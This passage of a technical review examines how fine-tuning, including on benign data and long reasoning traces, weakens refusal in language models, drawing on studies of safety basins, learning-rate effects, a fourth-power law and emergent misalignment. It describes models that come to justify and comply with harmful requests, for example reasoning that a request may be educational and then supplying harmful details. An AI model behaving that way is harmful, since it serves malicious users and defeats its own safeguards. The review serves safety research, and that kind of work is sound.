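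In their own test of SafeLoRA, the apparent trade-off between safety and accuracy depended heavily on which version was compared with ordinary LoRA. SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes after LoRA training to keep them closer to the direction of the model's original safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with a harmfulness rate of 6.9%. The safest SafeLoRA version had a rate of 2.5% but only 49.7% accuracy. The most accurate version reached 67.8% with a rate of 3.2%, less than half that of ordinary LoRA at nearly the same accuracy.

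Kim and colleagues tried to hold usefulness constant, but MT-Bench measures general chat quality, which the model already had. Qi and colleagues cite a leaderboard score of 6.27 for Llama-2-7b-Chat before any fine-tuning, higher than every score in the MT-Bench table above, though the judges differ, so this comparison is also rough. If fine-tuning did lower chat quality, a run that barely trained would do well on both safety and usefulness without showing that a model can learn something new and keep its refusals. The MT-Bench score is also imprecise. Kim and colleagues report 3.88 for the default Dolly run in one table and 4.46 in another, with the same ASR, and that gap is larger than the apparent gain from tuning.

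In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) avoid this problem by measuring accuracy on new tasks where the model has room to improve. Their main runs lasted two epochs, and they averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows two of their comparisons. The last column averages six general tests for Qwen. For Llama, it averages five tests, two of which measure refusal and resistance to jailbreaks.

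| Model and new task | Learning rate, batch size | New-task score | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | before training | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| | 1e-5, 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| | 5e-5, 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | before training | 60.0 | 56.3 |
| | 1e-5, 16 | 72.2 | 56.8 |
| | 5e-5, 128 | 69.4 | 23.3 |

In the Qwen runs, the higher learning rate improved performance on the new task by one point and reduced it elsewhere by nine. In the Llama runs, it gave worse results on both measures. These results are better evidence than the MT-Bench comparison that strong settings can damage a model without teaching it any more.

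These results also help clarify the effect of batch size. Joshi et al. found that, below the learning rate where severe forgetting begins, smaller batches generally learned the new task as well or better and didn't seem to cause extra forgetting. But Qi et al. and Kim et al. found that smaller batches did more harm. The extra updates from smaller batches can help a run with a low learning rate learn enough, but they can add to the damage if each update is already too large or the run is very long. The difference may also come from what the studies measured, since refusals could be more fragile than average performance across many abilities. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

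The cumulative learning rate again fails to predict the damage. In the Llama comparison, the gentle run used a fifth of the learning rate but took eight times as many steps, so its total was 1.6 times that of the run that lost 33 points. The distance the weights moved didn't reliably predict damage either. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of this distance and saw no noticeable difference between runs with and without severe forgetting. That conflicts with the link between distance and ASR that Kim and colleagues reported, though only Kim's study looked at refusals alone.

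Joshi and colleagues report refusal scores on WildGuardTest for the settings with the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average score on nine other tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.2% before training. It scored 75.1% after chemistry training, which raised its accuracy on that task from 33.9% to 68.6%. It scored 73.8% after training on software tools. It scored 65.2% after training on bar exam questions, which raised its accuracy on them from 49.7% to 73.0%.

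Joshi and colleagues found a trade-off between gains on the bar exam and losses on other tests. When they limited the average loss to two points, the best gain on the bar exam was 7.3 points. The settings that gained 23.3 points lost 9.9 on the other tests. Extra epochs at a low learning rate may not close this gap. In their experiments, a third epoch helped slightly but didn't match the gains from two epochs at higher rates.

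Self-distillation, a different training method, reduced the drop. The model writes its own answers, and a copy of it that can see the correct solution guides the training. On the bar exam, this gained 26.7 points with a drop of 5.4, and the WildGuardTest score was 70.9%.

Low learning rates hurt performance on the new task even more when that task was to memorize facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, a small learning rate cut Qwen3-4B's average loss on general tests from 9.6 points to 1.5. But accuracy on questions about fictional authors rose only from 53.5% to 65.8%, compared with 83.5% at the normal rate. The bar exam task also rewarded memorization, because many of its test questions were rewordings of training questions. This may be why low learning rates hurt performance so much on the bar exam and so little in chemistry, though this is an inference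 from a few tasks.

The same paper avoids most of this decline by varying the learning rate during training. Its schedule divides a base rate by the square root of the recent training loss and caps the result at a fixed maximum. Updates are therefore small at first, when the training loss is high, and grow as the model learns. Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% accuracy on the new facts with no average drop on the general tests, and Llama-3-8B reached 84.3% with an average drop of 1.2 points.

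## Whether refusal falls gradually or abruptly

A refusal rate can drop suddenly even when training changes the model smoothly. Changes in the weights, the refusal margin and the measured refusal rate are easy to confuse.

The weights can't jump, because each AdamW step is so small, though the direction they move in can change abruptly. The refusal margin for a given prompt can't strictly jump either, because a model's output scores are a continuous function of its weights, but it could hold steady for a while and then fall fast. The refusal rate can jump, because it turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no verdict.

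### How a steady decline can look like a plateau and a drop

Take again a model with one way to open a refusal and one way to comply. If it samples at temperature 1 and the margin is *m*, a logistic curve gives its chance of refusing:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose the average margin starts at 4 and training lowers it by 2 every ten steps. The table shows the refusal rate in percent on a test where every prompt has the same margin, and on one where margins vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3.

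| Step | Average margin | Same margin, temperature 1 | Same margin, temperature 0 | Varied margins, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98 | 100 | 91 |
| 10 | 2 | 88 | 100 | 75 |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | tie | 50 |
| 30 | −2 | 12 | 0 | 25 |
| 40 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

With identical prompts at temperature 1, the refusal rate falls 10 percentage points in the first ten steps and 38 in the next ten, although the margin falls by the same amount in both. A higher starting margin would keep the refusal rate nearly flat for longer. A model that started with a margin of 10 could lose 6 units and still refuse 98% of the time. At temperature 0, the same steady decline in margin would make the refusal rate drop from 100% to 0% when the margin crosses zero.

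The refusal rate falls more gradually when margins vary across prompts, because they cross zero at different times. With a standard deviation of 3, the refusal rate at temperature 0 falls by 16 to 25 percentage points every ten steps, without an abrupt collapse. A test made of similar, bluntly worded requests should therefore show a sharper drop than a varied one, even for the same model and training run.

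Large changes in the probability of refusal can also go undetected when a model rarely refuses. *Safety Offset Learning* compares pairs of original and rewritten prompts on one model before any fine-tuning. The average log-probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request" was −24.5 for the original prompts and −8.4 for the rewritten ones, so rewriting made the sentence about ten million times more likely. But its typical probability was then only about 1 in 4,000, and the phrase matcher had found no refusal in the answers to any of the 658 rewritten prompts.

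### The safety basin

The idea that refusal has a sharp edge owes much to Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They didn't train the models in their main experiment. They pushed the weights of four chat models in random directions and measured ASR at each distance:

$$f(\alpha) = \text{ASR}(\theta + \alpha \hat d), \qquad\qquad \hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\,\lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

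Here *d* is a random direction, and the second formula scales its part in each layer *i* to the norm of that layer's weights. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights have moved by 10% of their norm. With each new set of weights, the models answered 80 AdvBench requests using deterministic decoding, and the answers were scored by phrase matching.

The attack success rate stayed about as low as the original model's when the weights were close to the original, then rose to a high level farther out in what Peng and colleagues describe as a step. The safe region around the original weights is the safety basin, an idea that Kim and colleagues later borrowed. All four models had one, but the widths and depths differed, and the larger of two Llama-2 models had the wider basin. Scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually along the same kind of path.

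The step may be due in large part to how refusal was measured. The plots have about 20 points between α = −0.5 and 0.5, so neighboring points are about 5% of a layer's length apart, and a steep but smooth rise could fit between two of them. The temperature, scorer and prompts also make the change more likely to look abrupt. AdvBench requests resemble one another, so their margins are probably similar, while questions in an MMLU subject range from easy to hard. That difference in spread could explain why refusal fell abruptly and knowledge didn't, but this is an inference, since Peng and colleagues didn't measure margins.

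Phrase matching also counts nonsense as a failure to refuse. When its weights were moved α = 0.25 from the original in one direction, Llama-2-7B-Chat fluently began a guide to spreading computer viruses, but it still refused at the same distance in the opposite direction. At α = 0.5 in either direction, it produced gibberish. Broken text therefore explains part, but not all, of the high plateau outside the basin. Perplexity stayed low up to about α = 0.4, and judging the responses with Llama Guard 2 gave a basin of similar shape.

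Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned models, but on harmful examples. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs and found that Llama-2 moved farther from its starting point with each epoch until it had left the basin. Five checkpoints are too few to show how abruptly it left. When the data included an equal number of safety examples, the model stayed in the basin.

Later papers use the basin as a boundary that training should stay within. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of small weight changes that keep ASR below a chosen threshold, and tries to keep fine-tuning inside it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to derive a lower bound on the safety that remains after fine-tuning, given how far the weights have moved. It finds that Qwen2.5-7B has an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench after adding random noise with a standard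 deviation of 0.003 to the weights.

A guarantee of this kind covers very little movement. If all one knows is that the average score under noise of size σ is 0.9, the best possible guarantee after the weights have moved a distance *D* is

$$\text{score} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the score is again an average under noise. With σ = 0.003, the guarantee is down to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038. One AdamW step at 2e-5 that moves all 7.6 billion weights by the full amount covers a distance of about 1.7, over 400 times as far. The noise itself moves the weights by about 260 and does little harm.

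These distances are calculated, not measured in an experiment, but they show why the width of the basin in random directions is a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning. A tiny change in the worst direction could break a model that tolerates an enormous random one. Fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

### The fourth-power law

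Springer and colleagues theorize that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in weight space, and they analyze how quickly benign training moves the model along them. They argue that refusal falls along a smooth curve that starts very flat and then steepens, which makes the failure appear sudden.

They measure damage as lost log-likelihood, *L*, which is the drop in the average log-probability of the answers the model should give to harmful prompts. They assume that the original model is already optimal by this measure, so the slope there is zero and a small weight change does not change *L* to first order. The leading term is the same quadratic formula that Guo and colleagues used, based on the Fisher matrix. The sensitive directions are the leading eigenvectors of that matrix. Moving a distance *s* along one with eigenvalue λ increases *L* by ½λ*s*², so moving twice as far does four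 times as much damage.

The next step is to find how fast the weights move in those directions. Springer and colleagues replace training steps with gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and *H* is its matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the original weights, then after training time *t*

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3)$$

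The term in *t* gives the initial direction in which the weights move. The term in *t*² appears because the gradient changes as they move, which curves their path.

If the initial gradient avoids the sensitive directions, the term in *t* contributes nothing there. Suppose that *Hg* does point partly into them, and let γ be the size of that part, weighted by sensitivity. The weighted movement is then about γ*t*²/2, and putting it into the quadratic formula gives

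$$L \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

A model with only two weights shows the same effect. Suppose *x* helps with algebra, refusal depends on *y*, and the fine-tuning loss is −*x* − *bxy*. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient points only along *x*, so training initially puts no pressure on *y*. As *x* grows, raising *y* also begins to lower the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time *t*, *x* ≈ *t* and *y* ≈ *bt*²/2. If refusal loss is ½λ*y*², it grows as λ*b*²*t*⁴/8.

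If the initial gradient overlaps the sensitive directions, the weights move along them in proportion to training time *t* from the start, and the loss grows as *t*². Doubling the training time then multiplies the early loss by 4, compared with 16 when the initial gradient avoids those directions.

Refusal loss that grows as a fourth power can look very much like a threshold. Halfway to any given point, the loss is only 6% of its value at that point, and a quarter of the way there it is 0.4%. With a square law, the figures are 25% and 6%.

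Real gradients will rarely avoid the sensitive directions perfectly. Suppose movement along those directions is 0.1*t* + *t*², in arbitrary units, and the loss grows as the square of that movement. Doubling *t* from 0.01 to 0.02 then multiplies the loss by 4.8. The factor is 9 from 0.1 to 0.2, and 14.6 from 1 to 2. A researcher studying one model could therefore find roughly quadratic growth, roughly quartic growth, or something in between, depending on when in training they measured the loss.

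### From training time to training steps

For plain gradient descent with small steps, *t* is the cumulative learning rate. At a constant rate, doubling the number of steps doubles *t*. During a linear warm-up, *t* grows roughly with the square of the step count, so doubling the steps multiplies *t* by about 4. Early refusal loss then grows by a factor of about 16 if it follows *t*², or 256 if it follows *t*⁴. A sudden collapse in a plot of refusal against steps may therefore be partly due to the warm-up.

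AdamW complicates this because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can change the direction of the update. Suppose a model has two weights with gradients of 1 and 0.01, and only the second is sensitive. Plain gradient descent changes almost only the first, while AdamW's first step changes both by about the same amount. So an AdamW update can move along sensitive directions even when the gradient avoids them, and benign runs with AdamW may follow the square law more often than the theory suggests. This too is an inference, since Springer and colleagues analyze only gradient flow.

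The law describes only small *t*. As *t* grows, the terms left out of the expansion begin to matter, and the loss of refusals is limited because the refusal rate can't fall below zero. The law doesn't cover the plateaus that several studies found after the first epoch.

It is also a lower bound on the drop in log-likelihood, which can happen without any loss of refusals. For example, a model that switches from "I cannot help" to "I'm sorry, but no" assigns a lower log-likelihood to its old wording but still refuses.

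The analysis also depends on the assumption that the original model is optimal. This rules out any improvement from fine-tuning, yet some LoRA runs raised the refusal rate at first. If training could still make refusals more likely, the initial slope would not be zero, and refusal could rise or fall in direct proportion to *t*. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still requires that no small change can improve the model to first order.

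### A gap in the proof and what the experiments test

The published proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. Outside the sensitive directions, the weights move by an amount proportional to *t*, and the proof allows an error proportional to the cube of that movement. The bound is therefore a gain of order *t*⁴ minus an error of order *t*³. At *t* = 0.01, *t*³ is 100 times *t*⁴, so unless the constants are very favorable, the bound is negative at the small values of *t* where the law is supposed to hold.

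The argument can probably be repaired in an ideal case. If the initial movement changes no answer's probability to first order, the *t*³ term cancels and the loss begins at *t*⁴, though its coefficient includes another term besides γ. If any probability is still slightly sensitive to that movement at first order, a small *t*² term comes first. The paper doesn't make this repaired argument, which is also less informative about how fast a real model fails.

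The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues computed gradients for 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was guaranteed. The steep decline among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. In similar measurements by Guo and colleagues, the top direction alone accounted for 49% of the sensitivity of refusals.

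They also tested an overlap score, which multiplies the weight changes from a finished fine-tuning run by the Fisher matrix. In fully fine-tuned models, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary benign data. However, it did not identify 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had chosen because they weaken refusal, and it was not clearly related to harmfulness in LoRA runs. It also can't be used as a warning before training, because it requires the trained weights.

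The table gives the mean harmfulness of answers to AdvBench for the benign datasets, as a language-model judge scored them from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

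Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness and that degradation is unavoidable. But two of the Llama LoRA scores are essentially unchanged, slightly below the starting score. The theory predicts damage only when its conditions hold, and the experiments don't measure γ, so they can't show how often the conditions hold.

None of these results tests the exponent. The main text and appendices report only one harmfulness score for each finished run, and both a *t*² and a *t*⁴ curve can fit a single point. The law is best treated as a reason to expect slow starts in some runs, since no measurement yet supports an exponent of four.

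### Step-by-step evidence from harmful data

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. It tracked a refusal margin during training, which is the score of "I" as the first token minus the score of "Sure". At the start of runs that mixed harmful examples with dialogue summaries, "I" was the most likely first token for all the harmful test prompts in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, and after 20 to 25 in Llama-2-7B.

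Hu and colleagues report that the margin began to drop when ASR began to rise. From the logistic example, we would expect the margin to fall first, at least in a model that starts with a large one. Some prompts may have started with a small margin, or the margin may have fallen too quickly for the delay to be visible. Their description doesn't provide enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

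In a run on benign data alone, harmfulness stayed near the minimum at every checkpoint. The margin was also fairly stable in a run on a single benign example. These experiments show how fast refusal can flip, but refusal didn't collapse in the benign runs, so they can't be used to compare the shape of a benign collapse with the theory. The margin is also an ambiguous measure, because "I" can begin either "I can't" or "I can help". Hu and colleagues checked this by starting every harmful training answer with "I can help with this", and the score for "Sure" still rose.

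Their method for filtering training data connects with the fourth-power law. It estimates an example's effect on refusal from the overlap between that example's update and the gradient of the margin, both at the original weights. For *n* steps at a small learning rate η, they prove that

$$\text{effect of one example} = \eta \times \text{average overlap} + O(n\eta^2)$$

The possible error, relative to the main term, grows with the cumulative learning rate, *n*η. The estimate works well for harmful examples because the overlap is large. For benign examples with almost no overlap, the neglected term could be most of the effect, which is the case Springer and colleagues worry about.

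*RefusalGuard* tracked the internal directions associated with refusal while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. The directions drifted steadily from their original position, and ASR rose closely with the drift. Refusal therefore seems to have declined quickly but continuously rather than abruptly, although harmful data directly train the model not to refuse, which benign data may not do.

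Claims of a true phase transition come mostly from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated harmless questions. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weights changed direction sharply at one point in training, near when the bad behavior began. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the same kind of minimal LoRA adapter.

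At each step *t*, they compared the weights *v* five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$\text{turn}(t) = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means a complete reversal. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 of the first round of training, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds, when they alternated good and bad advice, the spike was gone, and the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

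Some of the abrupt change in behavior came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers in the training data. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

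Their test could also make a gradual change look abrupt. It uses eight questions and counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. If the average alignment score fell slowly past 30, the count could rise rapidly. They suggest that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure. For refusal, the margin is fairly close to one, so this problem is easier to avoid.

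A sharp change in one kind of bad behavior is weak evidence about when another will change. Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals. Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, and they note that a misaligned model may still handle openly harmful requests much as before. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint and found that false medical claims rose early in training, before malicious answers did.

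### How to tell a threshold from a steep curve

The most useful experiment would measure the refusal margin separately for each of a few hundred varied prompts, after every step of a benign run known to remove most refusals, such as one of the 25-step runs by Guo and colleagues. If the margins decline at a steady rate and the refusal rate drops as they cross zero, no threshold in training is needed to explain the drop. If there is a real threshold, the margins themselves would stay flat for many steps and then fall rapidly.

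The logistic curve gives a rough standard for calling a drop rapid. For prompts with equal margins, the chance of refusal falls from 90% to 10% as the margin falls by 4.4. In the earlier example, the margin falls by 2 every ten steps, so this takes 22 steps. If the observed drop took only two steps, the margin's decline must have sped up about elevenfold.

Spacing checkpoints more closely also helps distinguish a steep but smooth decline from a jump. Halving the distance between checkpoints roughly halves the largest change between neighbors on a smooth curve, but a jump stays the same size. Checkpoints can't be less than one training step apart, but a researcher can interpolate between the weights of two neighboring checkpoints in any proportion and test the resulting models. Peng and colleagues interpolated in this way between a pretrained model and its chat version.

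Repeating the run with half the learning rate and twice the steps would also be useful. If refusal depends smoothly on the cumulative learning rate, the drop should come at about the same total and take twice as many steps. If the drop shrinks or disappears, large individual updates probably contributed to the original drop. This comparison is only approximate with AdamW.

Averaging over seeds or prompts can make an abrupt drop in refusal look gradual. If refusal collapses within two steps for each of five seeds, but at different points between steps 5 and 25, the mean declines gradually. The curves for individual seeds and prompts are therefore more informative than the mean, even though each is noisier.

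Testing the exponent requires log-likelihoods and a constant learning rate with no warm-up. On a plot of log loss against log training time, the square law gives a slope of 2 and the fourth-power law a slope of 4. The slope can be measured only over a short range. If the loss is 0.01 after four steps, the square law predicts 0.04 after eight steps and 0.16 after sixteen, while the fourth-power law predicts 0.16 and 2.56. A loss of 2.56 would mean that the original answers had become about 13 times less likely, well outside the small changes that the theory covers. A lower learning rate would spread the same early changes over more steps and give more points on the plot.

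## Refusal loss during training on long reasoning traces

Developers often teach a model to reason by training it on long worked solutions written by a stronger model. These solutions, called reasoning traces, record the whole search for an answer, including false starts, checks and changes of plan. In the experiment that tracked this training most closely, the attack success rate (ASR) of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on the same problems without the traces raised it only to 23.3%. However, that model had never received the refusal training that chat models get, and experiments on chat models have found different amounts of refusal loss.

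### Eight epochs of mathematics

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, which could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and a program kept only those with correct final answers. The default run lasted eight epochs with a batch size of 256, or 80 steps per epoch and 640 in total. The learning rate rose to 5e-5 over the first 64 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If it reached zero, the cumulative learning rate was 0.016.

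The table tracks Qwen3-14B-Base through this run. The second column is calculated from the learning-rate schedule. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition math problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The last column is the average answer length on MATH500, an easier math test.

| Step | Share of cumulative learning rate | AIME24 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) | Answer length (tokens) |
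|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11.3 | 38.4 | 62.4 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 1% | 25.7 | 14.8 | 36.1 | 22,900 |
| 40 | 4% | 38.0 | 37.4 | 46.2 | 7,400 |
| 80 | 15% | 50.7 | 43.3 | 59.6 | 6,300 |
| 160 | 39% | 55.3 | 48.3 | 63.5 | 5,500 |
| 320 | 78% | 60.3 | 53.8 | 67.6 | 5,200 |
| 480 | 97% | 68.0 | 55.2 | 71.2 | 5,300 |
| 640 | 100% | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 | 5,300 |

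At step 20 the model was writing answers 20 times as long as before, and its programming and instruction-following scores had dropped by more than 20 points. Both scores later recovered and ended higher than they started. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery". They found the same dip with each of three random seeds, and also when they trained on programming problems instead of mathematics.

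Recovery seems to require a capable model. After the same training, Qwen3-1.7B's AIME24 score fell from 5.7% to 5.0%. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models learn the length of the traces without learning the methods in them.

The dip came when the model had received only 1% of the run's cumulative learning rate. It was mostly over by step 80, the end of the first epoch, so the table would look quite different if it included only end-of-epoch checkpoints.

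### Gentler and harsher schedules

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base at a learning rate of 1e-5, once for one epoch and once for two. Both models ended with IFEval scores more than 20 points below the starting score. Their cumulative learning rates suggest that these runs stopped during the dip, which would explain why the gentler training looks more harmful than the default run. The table lists their final scores among the early checkpoints of the default run, in order of cumulative learning rate.

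| Checkpoint | Cumulative learning rate | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default run, step 20 | 0.00016 | 68.2 | 25.7 | 36.1 |
| 1e-5, end of one epoch | 0.0004 | 82.2 | 28.7 | 40.5 |
| Default run, step 40 | 0.0006 | 88.3 | 38.0 | 46.2 |
| 1e-5, end of two epochs | 0.0008 | 88.9 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| Default run, step 80 | 0.0024 | 91.3 | 50.7 | 59.6 |

Both mathematics scores rise with the cumulative learning rate, whichever run the checkpoint comes from, and the IFEval scores nearly follow the same pattern. At these low cumulative rates, a fivefold reduction in the learning rate seems mainly to have slowed the same changes in the model. A developer who trains on long traces for few steps at a low learning rate could therefore end up with a model that is worse at general tasks than either the original or a fully trained one.

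The test for overtraining compared four training schedules. The first was the default run, and the second doubled its length to 16 epochs, which left scores stable or still improving. The third ran for 16 epochs with the learning rate held at 5e-5 after warm-up. Its AIME24 score held up, at 64.7%, but IFEval fell from 67.0% at step 800 to 60.9% at the end. The fourth used a constant rate of 1e-4 for 16 epochs, and its scores dropped sharply. AIME24 peaked at 56.7% after 320 steps and fell to 37.0%, while LiveCodeBench fell from 51.3% to 30.9%.

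Here the cumulative learning rate no longer predicts results well. The fourth run scored 49.7% on AIME24 at step 640, when its cumulative learning rate was 0.058. The third run scored 64.7% at its last step, with a slightly higher total of 0.061. Marek and colleagues also found that cumulative learning rate predicted forgetting poorly in very small models trained at high learning rates.

The number of passes over the data also affects reasoning performance. With training fixed at 640 steps and a batch size of 32, eight passes over about 2,500 problems gave an AIME24 score of 61.7%, while one pass over all 20,480 gave 48.0%. Kopiczko and colleagues also found a large benefit from repeating long solutions.

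Ren and colleagues report attack success rate only for the default schedule, so it is unknown whether the models trained at a learning rate of 1e-5 would have refused more harmful requests, or whether the overtrained models would have complied with even more.

### When harmful answers became more common

The attack success rates (ASR) come from 300 HEx-PHI requests sent to the checkpoints of Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5 after the reasoning was removed. Only a 5, which means the answer fully carries out the request, counted as a success.

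ASR rose substantially in all three models. A chart shows it at each checkpoint, but the paper gives exact figures only for Qwen3-14B, which went from 20.0% before training to 53.7% at step 640. Its average over the checkpoints was 44.8%, and this average gives a rough idea of when the rise happened. Define average progress as

$$\text{average progress} = \frac{\text{mean over checkpoints} - \text{starting value}}{\text{final value} - \text{starting value}}$$

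For ASR, this ratio is (44.8 − 20.0) / (53.7 − 20.0) = 0.74. For AIME24, the mean over the eight trained checkpoints in the first table is 46.9%, which gives a ratio of 0.63. A measure that rose by the same amount at every step would have a ratio of only 0.34 on these checkpoints, so most of the increase in both measures seems to have come early.

If ASR was never higher than at the last checkpoint, it must have averaged at least 36% across the four checkpoints in the first epoch, nearly halfway from its starting value to its final one. The average AIME24 score at those checkpoints was only a third of the way from its starting value to its final one. So harmful answers probably increased at least as early as reasoning improved, which matters for anyone hoping to choose a checkpoint with most of the reasoning skill and most of the refusals.

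These calculations are quite uncertain. ASR could have peaked in the middle of training and then fallen, in which case more of the rise may have come after the first epoch. The final ASR also has a 95% range of about ±5.6 points, which is wide enough that ASR and AIME24 could have risen at the same pace.

The earliest checkpoints are hard to interpret. At step 20, the share of helpful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary factual questions, had fallen from 94.4% to 49.5%. A model in that state may no longer refuse to help with a crime but still be unable to write an answer that scores a 5. ASR would then understate how far refusal had weakened, as it can after many epochs of training on short answers.

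### The same problems without the reasoning

Each solution in the training data consists of a long reasoning trace and a short step-by-step answer. Ren and colleagues made a second dataset by deleting the traces, then trained the same model on it with the same settings. Both runs had 640 steps and a cumulative learning rate of 0.016, so neither can explain a difference between the resulting models. The table compares these two models with the original. "Chat quality" is the average reward-model score for answers to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests.

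| | Before training | Trained without traces | Trained with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 20.0% | 23.3% | 53.7% |
| Self-justifying answers | 6.3% | 31.0% | 67.3% |
| AIME24 | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| Chat quality | 0.53 | 2.11 | 1.42 |

ASR rose ten times as much with traces as without them. The increase without traces was 3.3 points, or ten answers out of 300, which is within sampling error. Deleting the traces also made the increase much smaller in the other two models.

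Ren and colleagues argue that the traces train a model to look for another approach whenever it gets stuck, so it may treat its own tendency to refuse as one more obstacle. In their examples, the original model gave a short refusal. The trained model began with warnings, reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and then gave harmful details along with caveats.

They tested this idea by counting self-justifying answers, defined as those whose reasoning contains more than two markers such as an educational framing, a legal caveat or a phrase that accepts the user's goal. Across the checkpoints of the run with traces, the share of these answers correlated almost perfectly with ASR (0.979). The run without traces showed no such relationship (−0.253).

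That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the detector counts markers without adjusting for length, so a longer answer is more likely to pass the threshold whatever stance it takes on the request. Training without traces also raised the share of self-justifying answers from 6.3% to 31.0% while ASR barely changed, so the markers alone don't make an answer harmful.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the traces or the skill they teach caused the damage. The model trained without traces learned very little competition mathematics, so the two runs differ greatly in task performance. Ren and colleagues also trained the same model on long traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and its AIME24 score rose to 41.7%. They report no ASR for that run. If ASR had risen as much as it did with the mathematics traces, the style of reasoning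 would be a more likely cause than the amount of mathematics learned.

### Models that never learned to refuse

The main limitation of these results is that the training started from pretrained models, which Ren and colleagues chose because they wanted to study new skills and not the loss of old ones. Qwen3-14B-Base does refuse some harmful requests, but an ASR of 20.0% doesn't mean it refused the other 80%, because an answer that was vague, off topic or only partly useful would also have scored below 5.

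Some of the rise in ASR could therefore come from greater ability. However, the run without traces made the model better at following instructions and raised its chat quality more than the traces did, yet ASR hardly changed, so better general answers aren't enough to explain the 34-point rise. Better planning might still contribute, since the model learned to work through hard problems only in the run with traces.

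It is less clear how far the results apply to chat models, because thorough refusal training might make refusals more durable than behaviors learned in pretraining. However, Guo and colleagues found that 10,000 extra refusal examples didn't protect a chat model from 25 steps of full fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

### Reasoning models built from chat models

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared released reasoning models with the models they were trained from. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and a language-model judge scored the final answers without the reasoning. The starting models had attack success rates (ASRs) below 5%, and their reasoning versions had ASRs of 60% to 95%. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and their reasoning training was supervised, reinforcement learning or both.

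One of these models, s1.1-7B, was fine-tuned from the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 1,000 reasoning examples, so refusal loss didn't require a large dataset. But the number of examples alone doesn't show how much training the model received.

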